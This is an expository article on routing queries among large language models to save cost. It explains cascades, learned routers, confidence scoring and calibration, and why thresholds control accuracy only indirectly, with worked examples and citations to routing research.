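# Cost-Aware Routing Among Large Language Models: Why Thresholds Set Quality Only Indirectly

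## What a model router does and what its settings control

A model router is software that decides which of several large language models (the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) answers each query. A query is a single request from a person or another program, such as a question, a contract to summarise or a function to debug. The models the router can choose from are its model pool. The operator, the person or company running the router, uses it to save money and hopes to maintain average accuracy, the share of all queries answered correctly. Prices within one pool can differ about a hundredfold, and a cheap model handles many queries as well as an expensive one, so an application that sends everything to its strongest model pays for ability it often doesn't use.

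### Prices and the cost of a query

Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top general-release model for technical work, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At those rates, Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku for both input and output. OpenAI's prices are similar. Its *Flagship models* price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and in September it listed its small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

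A 600-token query with a 400-token answer costs about 2.1 cents on Fable 5.2 and 0.026 cents on Haiku 5.5 at Anthropic's rates. A million such queries would cost $20,800 on Fable 5.2 and $260 on Haiku 5.5.

The cost of a query also depends on how much the model writes. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the model the same task, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle, at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much a model works through a problem before answering. The drawing cost 0.0936 cents at low effort and 3.3826 cents at maximum effort, where the model produced more than 67,000 tokens. At maximum effort, the cheap model therefore cost more than the ordinary query above would cost on Fable 5.2.

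How much a router can save depends mainly on two quantities, as Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, set out. Let ρ be the ratio of the dear model's cost per query to the cheap model's, and φ the share of queries that go to the dear model. Compared with using the dear model for everything, the router divides the bill by

R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ).

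With a price ratio ρ of 80, sending a tenth of the queries to the expensive model cuts the total cost about 9-fold, while sending half of them there cuts it only about 2-fold. The saving can never exceed ρ. The formula also assumes that hard queries use no more tokens than easy ones, which is often false. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with a price ratio of 25 and 2% of queries going to the expensive model, for which the formula predicts a 16.9-fold saving. If those 2% use a hundred times as many tokens as the rest, the actual saving is 1.46-fold.

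### Cascades and learned routers

The two families of routers are cascades, which score answers, and learned routers, which score queries. A cascade first sends the query to a cheap model and computes a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the reply is to be correct. Based on that score, it either returns the reply or passes the query to a more expensive model, which is called escalation. A learned router uses a predictor trained on past results to estimate how well each model would do, then picks one without checking its answer. A cascade has more information, since a garbled or hesitant answer is evidence that the query alone can't provide, but it pays for the cheap answer even when it discards it. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a learned router can pick any model in a broad pool but can't revise its choice, while a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but must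 then move to the next model in a set order. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that working systems often combine the two approaches.

According to *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), most studies of cascades use two models and concentrate on the rule for accepting the cheaper model's answer or escalating the query. That rule is usually a threshold. With the threshold at 0.6, the cascade keeps any answer from the cheaper model that scores 0.6 or more and escalates the rest. At 0.8, it escalates more queries. Learned routers that choose between two models also have thresholds. RouteLLM, for example, estimates the probability that the stronger model's answer would beat the weaker one's, and sends the query to the stronger model when that probability reaches the threshold.

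Routers that choose among more than two models often use a cost weight. CARROT, a learned router, gives each model the score (1 − μ) × predicted accuracy − μ × cost and sends the query to the model with the highest score. The operator sets μ between 0 and 1. For example, if the router predicts that a cheap model has an 80% chance of answering correctly and an expensive one 95%, and their costs on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.01 and 0.80, then at μ = 0.1 the expensive model scores higher, 0.775 to 0.719. Above about 0.16, the router chooses the cheap model instead. This switching point varies with the predictions for each query, so it is hard to know in advance what mix of models a single weight will produce across all traffic.

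### Recorded answers, the oracle and the cost–quality curve

To grade a router properly, a researcher has to know how every model in the pool would have answered each query, including the models the router didn't pick. A live system doesn't provide this information because it calls only the models it needs. Researchers therefore run every model on every query once and save the replies with their grades and costs as a recorded-answer benchmark. To test a router, they look up the grade and cost of the model it picks for each query.

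RouterBench, one of the most widely used routing benchmarks, holds about 405,000 recorded outputs from eleven models, or roughly 37,000 queries with eleven answers each. Its tasks include school mathematics, general knowledge and short programming problems. RouterEval is far larger, with over 200 million performance records from more than 8,500 models. SPROUT covers 45,000 queries and 14 models.

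Most of the evidence on routing comes from tables like these, mostly for practical reasons. Once the table exists, trying a thousand thresholds takes almost no computation, and two research groups can compare routers on identical answers. Collecting the data is expensive, as Moslem and Kelleher point out, and the table needs refreshing whenever new models appear, but many tables aren't refreshed. RouterBench's pool includes Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, all several generations old by late 2026.

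Recorded answers also allow a comparison with an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly and usually picks the cheapest of them. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), an oracle reached 97.8% accuracy for $0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A router that predicted success from a model's internal activity before the model wrote anything reached 94.1% for $0.43. It sent 39% of the problems to a specialised maths model that the oracle used for only 6%.

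An oracle's accuracy is the highest any router can reach with a given pool of models. *PROTEUS* (Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru, 2026) reports oracle accuracy of 91.4% on RouterBench and 98.6% on SPROUT, so no router can reach 95% on the RouterBench queries with those eleven models, whatever its settings. The best single model there, GPT-4, reaches 77.9% and costs $3.30 per thousand queries, compared with $0.39 for the oracle. Good routing could in principle be both cheaper and more accurate than using the strongest model alone.

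These ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because a model that answers the same question twice may be right once and wrong once. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) observes that where a benchmark stores one right-or-wrong grade per model and query, its oracle counts a query as solved if any model's single recorded answer was right. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly half the time, independently and at random. The oracle has a 75% chance of counting the question as solved, but a router that chooses one model can't do better than 50%.

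A router's cost–quality curve lies below the ceiling. To draw it, a researcher varies the router's setting and plots the average cost and accuracy at each value. Bhatti and colleagues measured CARROT on RouterBench at three settings, which give a very sparse curve. A cost weight of 0.1 gave 74.9% accuracy at $1.34 per thousand queries, 0.5 gave 67.9% at $0.21, and 0.9 gave 52.9% at $0.09. A router whose curve lies above another's is more accurate at the same cost.

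Papers often summarize the whole curve as one number, such as the area under it. Moslem and Kelleher report Wu and colleagues' (2026) objection that such numbers conflate how well the router tells easy queries from hard ones with how well a particular threshold suits a particular requirement. A router can score well on area partly because the large model in its pool is strong. For an operator who needs one point on the curve, how well the threshold suits the requirement matters more.

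### Asking for 90%

Suppose an operator wants at least 90% of answers to be correct at the lowest possible cost. Researchers write the problem in this form, as minimising average cost subject to a floor on average accuracy. But the router lets the operator set a threshold or a cost weight, not a target accuracy.

The difficulty shows up in a line of arithmetic. In a two-model cascade,

average accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q,

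where a is the share of cheap answers the cascade accepts, p is the accuracy of those accepted answers, and q is the dear model's accuracy on the queries that escalate. Say a threshold of 0.6 leads the cascade to accept 70% of the cheap answers, 95% of them correct, and the dear model gets 75% of the escalated queries right. The average is 89%, just short. If the dear model gets 80% of them right, the average is 90.5% and the operator has met the target. The threshold is 0.6 in both cases. It fixes the rule for accepting an answer, and the accuracy then depends on the models and the queries.

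In practice, the operator tries several settings on a sample of queries with known answers, measures the accuracy of each, and keeps the cheapest one that is accurate enough. Bhatti and colleagues quote RouteLLM's instruction to "calibrate thresholds using a sample of queries" and stress that this is inconvenient. A company that promises 95% accuracy to premium customers and 75% to economy customers needs two settings, and must retune whenever a promise changes.

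An average can also hide failures on one type of query, and tuning can't fix this. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 99% of traffic but wrong on every question of one critical type, such as interactions between medicines. Sending everything to it meets a 99% target exactly. They suggest setting a separate minimum quality for each important group of queries, which reduces savings and requires more measurement.

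Operators of other computing services are used to setting performance targets more directly. Bhatti and colleagues contrast routers with Clipper, a 2017 system for serving machine-learning models, which accepts a latency target (a maximum response time) and adjusts itself to meet it. Clipper increases the load in small steps while responses arrive in time and cuts it sharply when they don't, a rule called additive increase, multiplicative decrease. INFaaS, from 2021, also accepts an accuracy requirement, such as 70%, but it picks among versions of a single model architecture, which is a narrower task than choosing among unrelated language models for each query.

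Latency is easier to control than correctness because a system can measure latency on every request. As Bhatti and colleagues acknowledge, a deployed system normally has no labels showing whether its answers were right, and an operator who wants them has to sample some of the traffic and have people or another model grade it. A router therefore can't simply correct itself from one response to the next, as Clipper does for latency.

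### Three claims in one sentence

In January 2026, Bhatti and colleagues described the relation between a router's parameters and its results as "indirect, non-monotonic, and dataset-dependent", citing the RouterBench and RouterEval papers. They use this claim to motivate PROTEUS, a router that takes an accuracy target as an input. Their description combines three claims that could be true or false separately, so each needs its own test.

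A setting's effect on accuracy is indirect if an operator can't work out the accuracy from the setting and has to measure it. This can be tested by predicting accuracy from the setting alone, before grading any answers, and then checking how far off the prediction is. Indirectness by itself is only a moderate nuisance. If accuracy always rose with the threshold, an operator with a graded sample could close in on 90% accuracy by repeatedly adjusting the threshold and measuring the result.

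That search would be unreliable if accuracy were non-monotonic, meaning that it didn't always move in one direction as the threshold rose. An operator could then raise the threshold, send more queries to the expensive model, spend more, and get fewer correct answers. This can happen if the cheap model had answered some of the newly escalated queries correctly and the expensive model gets them wrong. The test holds the queries and models fixed, moves the threshold step by step, and checks for drops in accuracy larger than chance would produce.

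Dataset dependence means that the same setting can give different accuracy when the queries change. A setting that gives 90% on customer-service questions might give 80% on legal ones, even if accuracy rises smoothly with the threshold on both. In Bhatti and colleagues' tests, CARROT's middle setting, a cost weight of 0.5, gave 67.9% on RouterBench and 83.9% on SPROUT. The two benchmarks differ in their pools of models as well as their queries, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to the queries. A test of dataset dependence would need to change only the queries.

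## How a cascade decides when to escalate

A cascade applies its threshold to one answer at a time. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. The cheap model replies "1869", and the reply scores 0.83. With a threshold of 0.8, the cascade returns that reply, but with a threshold of 0.9 it sends the original question to the expensive model and returns that model's answer without scoring it. The cascade does not check whether 1869 is correct in either case.

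A good score can make a cascade more accurate than either of its models. If two models are each right half the time, independently, a learned router reaches only 50% accuracy, while an oracle reaches 75%. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a cascade would also reach 75% if its score identified every wrong answer from the first model, though no real score is that good. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the cascade escalates queries at random, at extra cost.

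With more than two models, the same step repeats. The operator orders the models by cost and gives each model j except the last its own threshold τ_j. A query stops at the first model whose answer has a score s_j of at least τ_j, or at the last model if no earlier answer qualifies. If it stops at model i, it costs c_1 + c_2 + … + c_i. In a three-model cascade with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6, a query whose answers score 0.85 and then 0.7 stops at the second model and costs c_1 + c_2.

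### FrugalGPT and its trained scorer

Earlier machine learning systems also ran a cheap model first, but they handled tasks with a fixed list of possible labels. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) extended the idea to language models that write free text. The study used 12 commercial models from five providers at March 2023 prices, when processing a prompt cost 150 times as much with GPT-4 as with the small GPT-J.

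The confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, was the output of DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any in the pool. DistilBERT had been trained on graded examples to predict, from a query and an answer, whether the answer was correct.

Chen and colleagues then had to choose which models to include, in what order, and with what thresholds. They looked for the combination that gives the highest average performance while keeping the average cost per query within a budget b. An operator who needs a fixed accuracy, such as 90%, has the reverse problem of minimising cost, and *Is Escalation Worth It?* treats the two problems as descriptions of the same trade-off. Trying every list of models with every combination of thresholds takes too much computation, so Chen and colleagues skipped lists whose models rarely disagreed and estimated performance by interpolating from a few samples.

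FrugalGPT gives an example using HEADLINES, a set of 10,000 financial news headlines from which a model must determine which way the gold price moved. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimiser selected GPT-J, then J1-L (a model from AI21), then GPT-4. The cascade kept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-L's if it scored above 0.37. The same scorer produced both scores, so it's hard to read either threshold as a standard of quality. The thresholds are the values that did best on the training examples within that budget.

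This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because, on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right. Chen and colleagues also found that a cascade could match the best single model while saving 98.3% on HEADLINES, 73.3% on a set of legal sentences and 59.2% on a reading-comprehension set. These figures depend on 2023 prices and on comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-3, so they are of little use for estimating what a cascade would save today.

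Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs labelled examples that resemble the live queries. They treat training as a one-time cost that pays off when the cascade answers more queries than were used to train it.

### AutoMix and self-checking

*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the trained scorer by having the cheap model check its own answer. Each task came with a text, such as an article, a story or a dialogue. After answering, the model receives the text, the question, its answer and four worked examples of checking, and judges whether the answer is correct. The cascade samples several verdicts with increased randomness and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as the confidence score. In one example, Llama 2 13B read that Shen Nong first drank tea in about 2737 BC but answered that he did so in 1990. When it checked the answer, it rejected it because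 the text didn't mention 1990.

Aggarwal and colleagues tried both an ordinary threshold and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) as rules for acting on the score. A POMDP chooses actions when the true situation is hidden and the evidence about it is noisy. Here the hidden part is how well each model would do on the query. The POMDP learns from as few as 50 examples how well the models tend to do at each score, then picks the action with the highest expected value of performance − λ × cost, where λ is a cost weight.

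On a set of questions about research papers, with Mistral 7B as the small model, very low scores tended to mark questions that GPT-4 would also get wrong. A threshold has to escalate those questions, but the POMDP returned the small model's answer and saved the cost of calling GPT-4.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether each method gained more accuracy per unit of spending than a random mix of the small and large models. Their version of FrugalGPT did worse than random mixing in 4 of 15 combinations of small model and dataset. AutoMix did slightly worse than random mixing in one combination when it used a threshold and in none when it used the POMDP. AutoMix suits tasks that provide a text to check answers against, and Aggarwal and colleagues exclude factual questions asked without one.

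### Other sources of confidence scores

The cheapest scores come from token probabilities. At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and some providers return the probabilities of the likeliest few along with the answer. One score built from them is the token margin, the average gap between the top two candidates:

margin = (1/L) × Σ (p_j1 − p_j2).

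Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_j1 and p_j2 are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at position j, rescaled so that the probabilities of the listed candidates add up to 1. For example, the top two candidates in a two-token answer might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03 at the first position and 0.60 and 0.30 at the second. Without rescaling, the gaps are 0.92 and 0.30, and the margin is their average, 0.61. *Is Escalation Worth It?* also tests the lowest probability of any token in the answer, which is 0.60 in this example, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the cascade would accept this answer if it used the geometric mean and escalate it if it used either of the other two scores.

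These scores cost nothing extra, but the operator needs a provider that reports the probabilities. Shaikh (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that many commercial services return them only after the answer is complete, or not at all. For free-text answers, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, instead used a follow-up prompt to ask the model whether its answer was true and took the probability of "Y" as the score. This requires a second, short call.

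Stated confidence is simpler still. The cascade prompts the model to say how sure it is, as a percentage. This uses a few extra tokens, or another call if the question is sent separately, and works with any provider. The percentages are often unreliable, and sometimes the reply contains no usable number. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on 2,100 decisions in scoring educational assessments. One small model, Gemini Lite, reported confidence in such a narrow range that no threshold brought the cascade close to the large model's accuracy.

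A cascade can also ask the cheap model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. The cost grows almost in proportion to the number of samples, as Loo (2025) found in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*. Repeated samples also share the model's systematic errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) instead compares answers from two different cheap models, accepts the answer if they agree and otherwise calls a panel of four. This method answered 70.0% of problems correctly on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 36.7% for repeated sampling of one model at the same average number of calls.

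*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of these signals on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance, and none of the signals was reliable enough to use alone.

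Some tasks allow an automatic check, such as running generated code against tests. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that a check catches only the errors it tests for. If a cheap model extracts the date, account number and total from an invoice, a program can confirm that all three are present and that the total is a number, but still accept a wrong account number.

### Why raw scores run high

Most of these scores lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities of being right, but they are usually too high. After pre-training, in which language models learn to predict text, their probabilities for the next token are fairly accurate. The later training that turns the models into assistants makes these probabilities less accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes this partly to the reward models that grade answers during this training, which often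 favour confident answers, correct or not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training and evaluation reward confident guessing.

A model's stated confidence can be further from its accuracy than the confidence implied by its token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions.

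Overconfidence also pushes the scores close together. Zellinger and Thomson found that raw token probabilities cluster near 1.0, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 can matter a great deal. Before calibrating, they spread out the values near 1.0 by replacing each probability p with log(1/(1 − p)), which turns 0.98 into 3.9 and 0.99 into 4.6.

### Calibrating the scores

Calibration adjusts a score so that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The operator grades a sample of the cheap model's answers and fits a function from raw scores to observed accuracy.

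Logistic calibration, or Platt scaling, assumes a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. In the form that *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses, it converts the score p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by a, adds b, and converts the result back to a probability. Fitting picks the a and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. If the scores are already accurate, it returns a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves them unchanged.

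Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score. Where a score has lower accuracy than the score just below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined accuracy.

Suppose an operator grades 100 answers with four distinct raw scores:

| Raw score | Answers | Correct | Isotonic score | Logistic score |
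|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The answers scored 0.95 were right less often than those scored 0.90 (60% against 70%), so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both a calibrated score of 0.65, since 26 of the 40 answers were right. The logistic fit, with a about 0.64 and b about −0.92, keeps all four scores distinct. On the raw scores, a threshold of 0.8 accepts every answer, and 76% of them are right. On either calibrated scale, the same threshold accepts only the 50 highest-scored answers, of which 90% are right. At a threshold of 0.65, isotonic calibration accepts 90 answers and logistic calibration accepts 70.

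Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, but *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns that it overfits small samples, while logistic calibration needs less data but errs when the true curve has a different shape. Isotonic regression also merges confidence levels, which leaves fewer places to put a threshold. Across 22 pairs of model and task, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, sometimes leaving only one, while logistic calibration kept them all.

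Neither method makes a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Logistic calibration normally keeps answers in the same order, so an operator who adjusts the threshold to match gets the same decisions as before. The AUROC measures how well a score separates answers. It is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can be well calibrated and still rank answers no better than guessing. In *Provable Limits*, Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of a set of science questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509.

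Elbakoury and colleagues calculate how little a calibrated score can save when it doesn't distinguish between queries. Suppose a cheap model is right 90% of the time, an expensive one is right 99% of the time, and every query gets a score of 0.90. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't show which queries to escalate. To average 98%, the system must send 88.9% of queries to the expensive model. If that model costs 25 times as much, the bill falls by a factor of only 1.12 compared with using it for every query. A cascade would save even less, because it also pays for the cheap answers it discards.

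### What an escalated query costs

An escalated query pays for both models. If c1 and c2 are the average costs of a query on the cheap and the expensive model, and e is the share of queries that escalate, a cascade costs c1 + e × c2 per query. Sending everything to the expensive model costs c2. The cascade therefore saves money only while

e < 1 − c1/c2.

If the cheap model costs 1 per query and the expensive model costs 10, a cascade that escalates 20% of queries costs 3 per query, which is 70% less than sending every query to the expensive model. At 50% it costs 6. At 90% it costs 10 and saves nothing, and at 100% it costs 11. A learned router that sent the same 20% straight to the expensive model would cost 2.8, because the cheap model wouldn't run on those queries.

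Any extra cost of scoring counts as part of c1. With the same prices, the limits are:

| How the cascade scores an answer | Cost before any escalation | Saves money while the escalated share is below |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from the same call | 1 | 90% |
| One self-check costing as much as the answer | 2 | 80% |
| Agreement among 5 answers | 5 | 50% |
| Agreement among 10 answers | 10 | never |

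Zellinger and Thomson left out repeated sampling because of its cost. When they wrote, Llama 3.1 405B typically cost 15 times as much as the 8B version, so 15 samples from the small model cost as much as one answer from the large one.

Like the formula for a router's saving, the formula for a cascade's saving gives too high a figure when hard queries use more tokens than the rest. Suppose that the cheap model costs 1 per query, that half the queries escalate, and that the expensive model costs 15 per query on those and would cost 5 on the rest. Using the expensive model for everything costs 10 per query on average, and the cascade costs 1 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.5. The saving is 15%, but the simple formula gives 40%.

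With three or more models, an operator can't rely on the break-even rule to decide whether to drop one. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with costs of 1, 2 and 100. The first model accepts only 10% of queries, short of the 50% it would need to break even against the second model alone. But removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22. The second model would answer that 10% correctly, but its score is too low for the cascade to accept, so those queries go on to the third model at a cost of 100 each.

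A cascade can also escalate before the small model finishes an answer, which saves tokens that would be discarded. Shaikh tested a cascade that tracked the small model's token probabilities as it wrote and escalated as soon as success looked unlikely. On 257 programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model backed by a 7-billion-parameter one, this reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than waiting for complete answers. Tokens from both models were counted equally, so the saving in money could be different.

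### What the threshold fixes

A threshold of 0.8 fixes which scores the cascade accepts, but the share of queries that reach 0.8 depends on the queries. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, GPT-4o mini's token probabilities showed complete certainty on 45.7% of MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and 76.2% of TriviaQA (trivia questions). The TriviaQA figure includes any answers the model rated as certainly wrong. A cascade that accepted only fully certain answers would keep very different shares of the two sets.

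*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows the same problem in a cascade of models that grade other models' answers. On every benchmark, the threshold was set to the lowest value at which the accepted grades were at least 97% accurate on a calibration sample. The escalated share ranged from 92.3% to 100%. A threshold chosen on one benchmark accepted almost no grades on the others.

The escalated share determines a cascade's cost by simple arithmetic, at least when queries cost about the same. Accuracy also depends on how often the models are wrong on the particular queries that escalate, as *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) points out, and these tend to be the hard ones. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine traffic that is half easy and half hard. The cheap model answers the easy half correctly, and a perfect score escalates the rest. The expensive model is right on every easy query and 20% of the hard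 ones, which gives it 60% accuracy overall. Applying that 60% to the escalated half predicts 80% accuracy for the cascade. The actual figure is 60%, because the expensive model sees only hard queries.

The accuracy of the accepted answers can shift as well. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tests a cascade built on Laya, a model that makes structured decisions about things like invoices and security incidents. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate among accepted decisions below 10%, but the rate rose from 9.2% on the sample used to choose the threshold to 14.0% on new items.

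## How a learned router chooses before any answer is written

Unlike a cascade, a learned router has no answer to score, so its choices are only as good as its predictions from the query.

### Predicted accuracy minus weighted cost

Most learned routers choose in the same way. An encoder, a small model that reads text and outputs numbers, turns the query into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. From the embedding, a predictor estimates each model's chance of answering correctly. The router subtracts a penalty for each model's cost and picks the model with the highest result. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, in *Causal LLM Routing*, write the score of model t on query x as

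score = a_x(t) − λ × c_x(t),

where a_x(t) is the model's accuracy on the query, c_x(t) is its cost, and λ is the cost weight, which is zero or more. The router fills in a_x(t), and often c_x(t), with predictions. CARROT's weight μ gives the same choices when λ = μ/(1 − μ) and both formulas measure cost on the same scale.

Suppose a user asks how much tax is due on the sale of an inherited house, and the pool has three models. With costs in dollars per thousand queries, two cost weights give these scores:

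| Model | Cost per 1,000 queries | Predicted accuracy | Score at λ = 0.002 | Score at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.30 | 70% | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| Medium | $3 | 86% | 0.854 | 0.830 |
| Large | $20 | 94% | 0.900 | 0.740 |

The router picks the medium model at a cost weight of 0.01 and the large one at 0.002. A weight of 0.01 means the operator will pay up to $1 more per thousand queries for each extra percentage point of predicted accuracy, and a weight of 0.002 raises that limit to $5. Moving from the medium model to the large one adds 8 points for $17 more per thousand queries, or about $2.13 a point, which is within the limit only at the lower weight.

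The router picks a cheaper model for an easier query at both settings. If the user asks to convert 5 miles to kilometres and the predictions are 97%, 98% and 99%, the router picks the medium model at 0.002 and the small one at 0.01.

Tsiourvas and colleagues prove that the model chosen for any one query changes only at a few values of the weight. The tax question goes to the medium model at every weight from about 0.005 to 0.059. Other queries switch at other values, so raising the weight moves traffic to cheaper models a few queries at a time.

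Prediction errors matter most when two models have nearly equal scores. *CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between the best and second-best scores the margin. A query with a small margin needs very precise predictions. For the tax question, the margin at 0.002 is 0.046. If the large model's real chance of success were 89% instead of the predicted 94%, the medium model would be the better choice, but the router would still choose the large one.

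### Where the predictions come from

The simplest predictor is nearest neighbours. The operator keeps a set of past queries and records which models answered each correctly. When a new query arrives, the router finds the past queries with the most similar embeddings and calculates the share that each model answered correctly. If the medium model answered 17 of the 20 nearest queries correctly, its predicted accuracy on the new query is 85%.

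Another common choice is a classifier trained on the same right-or-wrong grades. Somerstep and colleagues built CARROT in both forms. The classifier version fine-tunes RoBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it, to output one probability for each model in the pool. These predictions share every layer of the network except the last, so what it learns about a query from one model's grades can help it predict the other models' grades. However, *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that *LLMRouterBench*, a 2026 benchmark, found that several sophisticated routers don't consistently beat simple baselines.

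CARROT also predicts cost, since nobody knows in advance how many tokens a model will write. On SPROUT, the benchmark that Somerstep and colleagues built to train the router, CARROT predicts input and output token counts and multiplies them by the prices. An operator can therefore update the prices without retraining.

CARROT predicts accuracy and cost separately and applies the cost weight afterwards, so the same predictors work for every weight. A router trained directly for one weight must be retrained whenever the operator changes it. Somerstep and colleagues found that CARROT performed as well as a router of that kind. They also proved that, under certain assumptions about how smoothly accuracy and cost vary from query to query, no other method's worst-case error can shrink faster than CARROT's as the training set grows.

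Tsiourvas and colleagues train their router to make good choices directly, because the errors in separate predictions can compound. Their main complaint is that most learned routers need every model's answer to every training query. A company that already runs a router has a log of only one answer for each query, from the model the old router picked. If the old router sent the small model only easy queries, the small model looks excellent in the log, and a predictor trained on that log will send the small model hard queries too.

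Their correction starts from a predicted score r for each model and query. Where the log shows that the model did answer, they adjust r using the observed score y and the probability p that the old router would pick that model for such a query:

estimate = r + (y − r)/p.

With r = 0.6, y = 1 and p = 0.2, the estimate is 2.6. That makes no sense as the score for a single query, but the average over many queries is right if either the r values or the p values are right. The method works only if the old router gave every model some chance of being chosen for every type of query. A router with a fixed threshold doesn't do this, since it always sends the same query to the same model. An operator who wants to learn from logs therefore has to send some queries to a randomly chosen model and grade the answers.

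### Hybrid LLM and the quality gap

A router choosing between two models can predict the difference in quality between their answers without estimating how accurate each model is. *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) defines a query's quality gap as the quality of the small model's answer minus the quality of the large model's. It measures quality with BART score, an automatic metric built on the language model BART. The router, a 300-million-parameter model, estimates the probability that the gap is zero or more and sends queries that score above a threshold to the small model.

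By this definition, a query is easy if the small model does about as well on it as the large one. A question that both models get wrong therefore counts as easy, and sending it to the small model saves money without making the result worse. As a result, the score doesn't measure how many of the small model's answers are right.

For training, Ding and colleagues took 10,000 queries from MixInstruct, a collection of instructions that covers tasks such as question answering and summarization, and generated ten answers to each from every model. They trained three versions of the router:

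- The deterministic version compares one answer from each model and labels the query 1 if the small model's answer was at least as good, and 0 otherwise.
- The probabilistic version uses the sampled answers. If the small model does at least as well in 70% of the comparisons, the label is 0.7.
- The transformed version counts the small model's answer as good enough if it is worse by no more than a margin t.

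Ding and colleagues added the margin because a much weaker small model almost never gives the better answer. When they paired FLAN-T5, with 800 million parameters, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probabilistic label was 0 for almost 90% of queries, which left the router little to learn from. They set the margin, t, to the value that spread the labels as far apart as possible. With 40% of queries going to FLAN-T5, quality was 10.3% lower than with Llama 2 alone when the router used the margin, and 13.8% lower when it used the deterministic labels. The margin also changes the meaning of the threshold. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the small model's answer is worse by no more than t, and t differs from one pair of models to another.

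We can infer little about quality from the share of queries sent to the small model unless we also know which models are paired. When the transformed router sent 40% of queries to the small model, quality fell by 2.9% for Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5, but did not fall for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

### RouteLLM and human preferences

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) also chooses between two models, but learns from people's votes. It uses about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one or declare a tie. The votes covered 64 models, and the average pair met in fewer than 0.1% of them. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by Arena score, called the top two tiers strong and the third weak, and trained the router to predict the probability that a strong model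 beats a weak one on a given query. The training data includes the query and the winner but not the answers.

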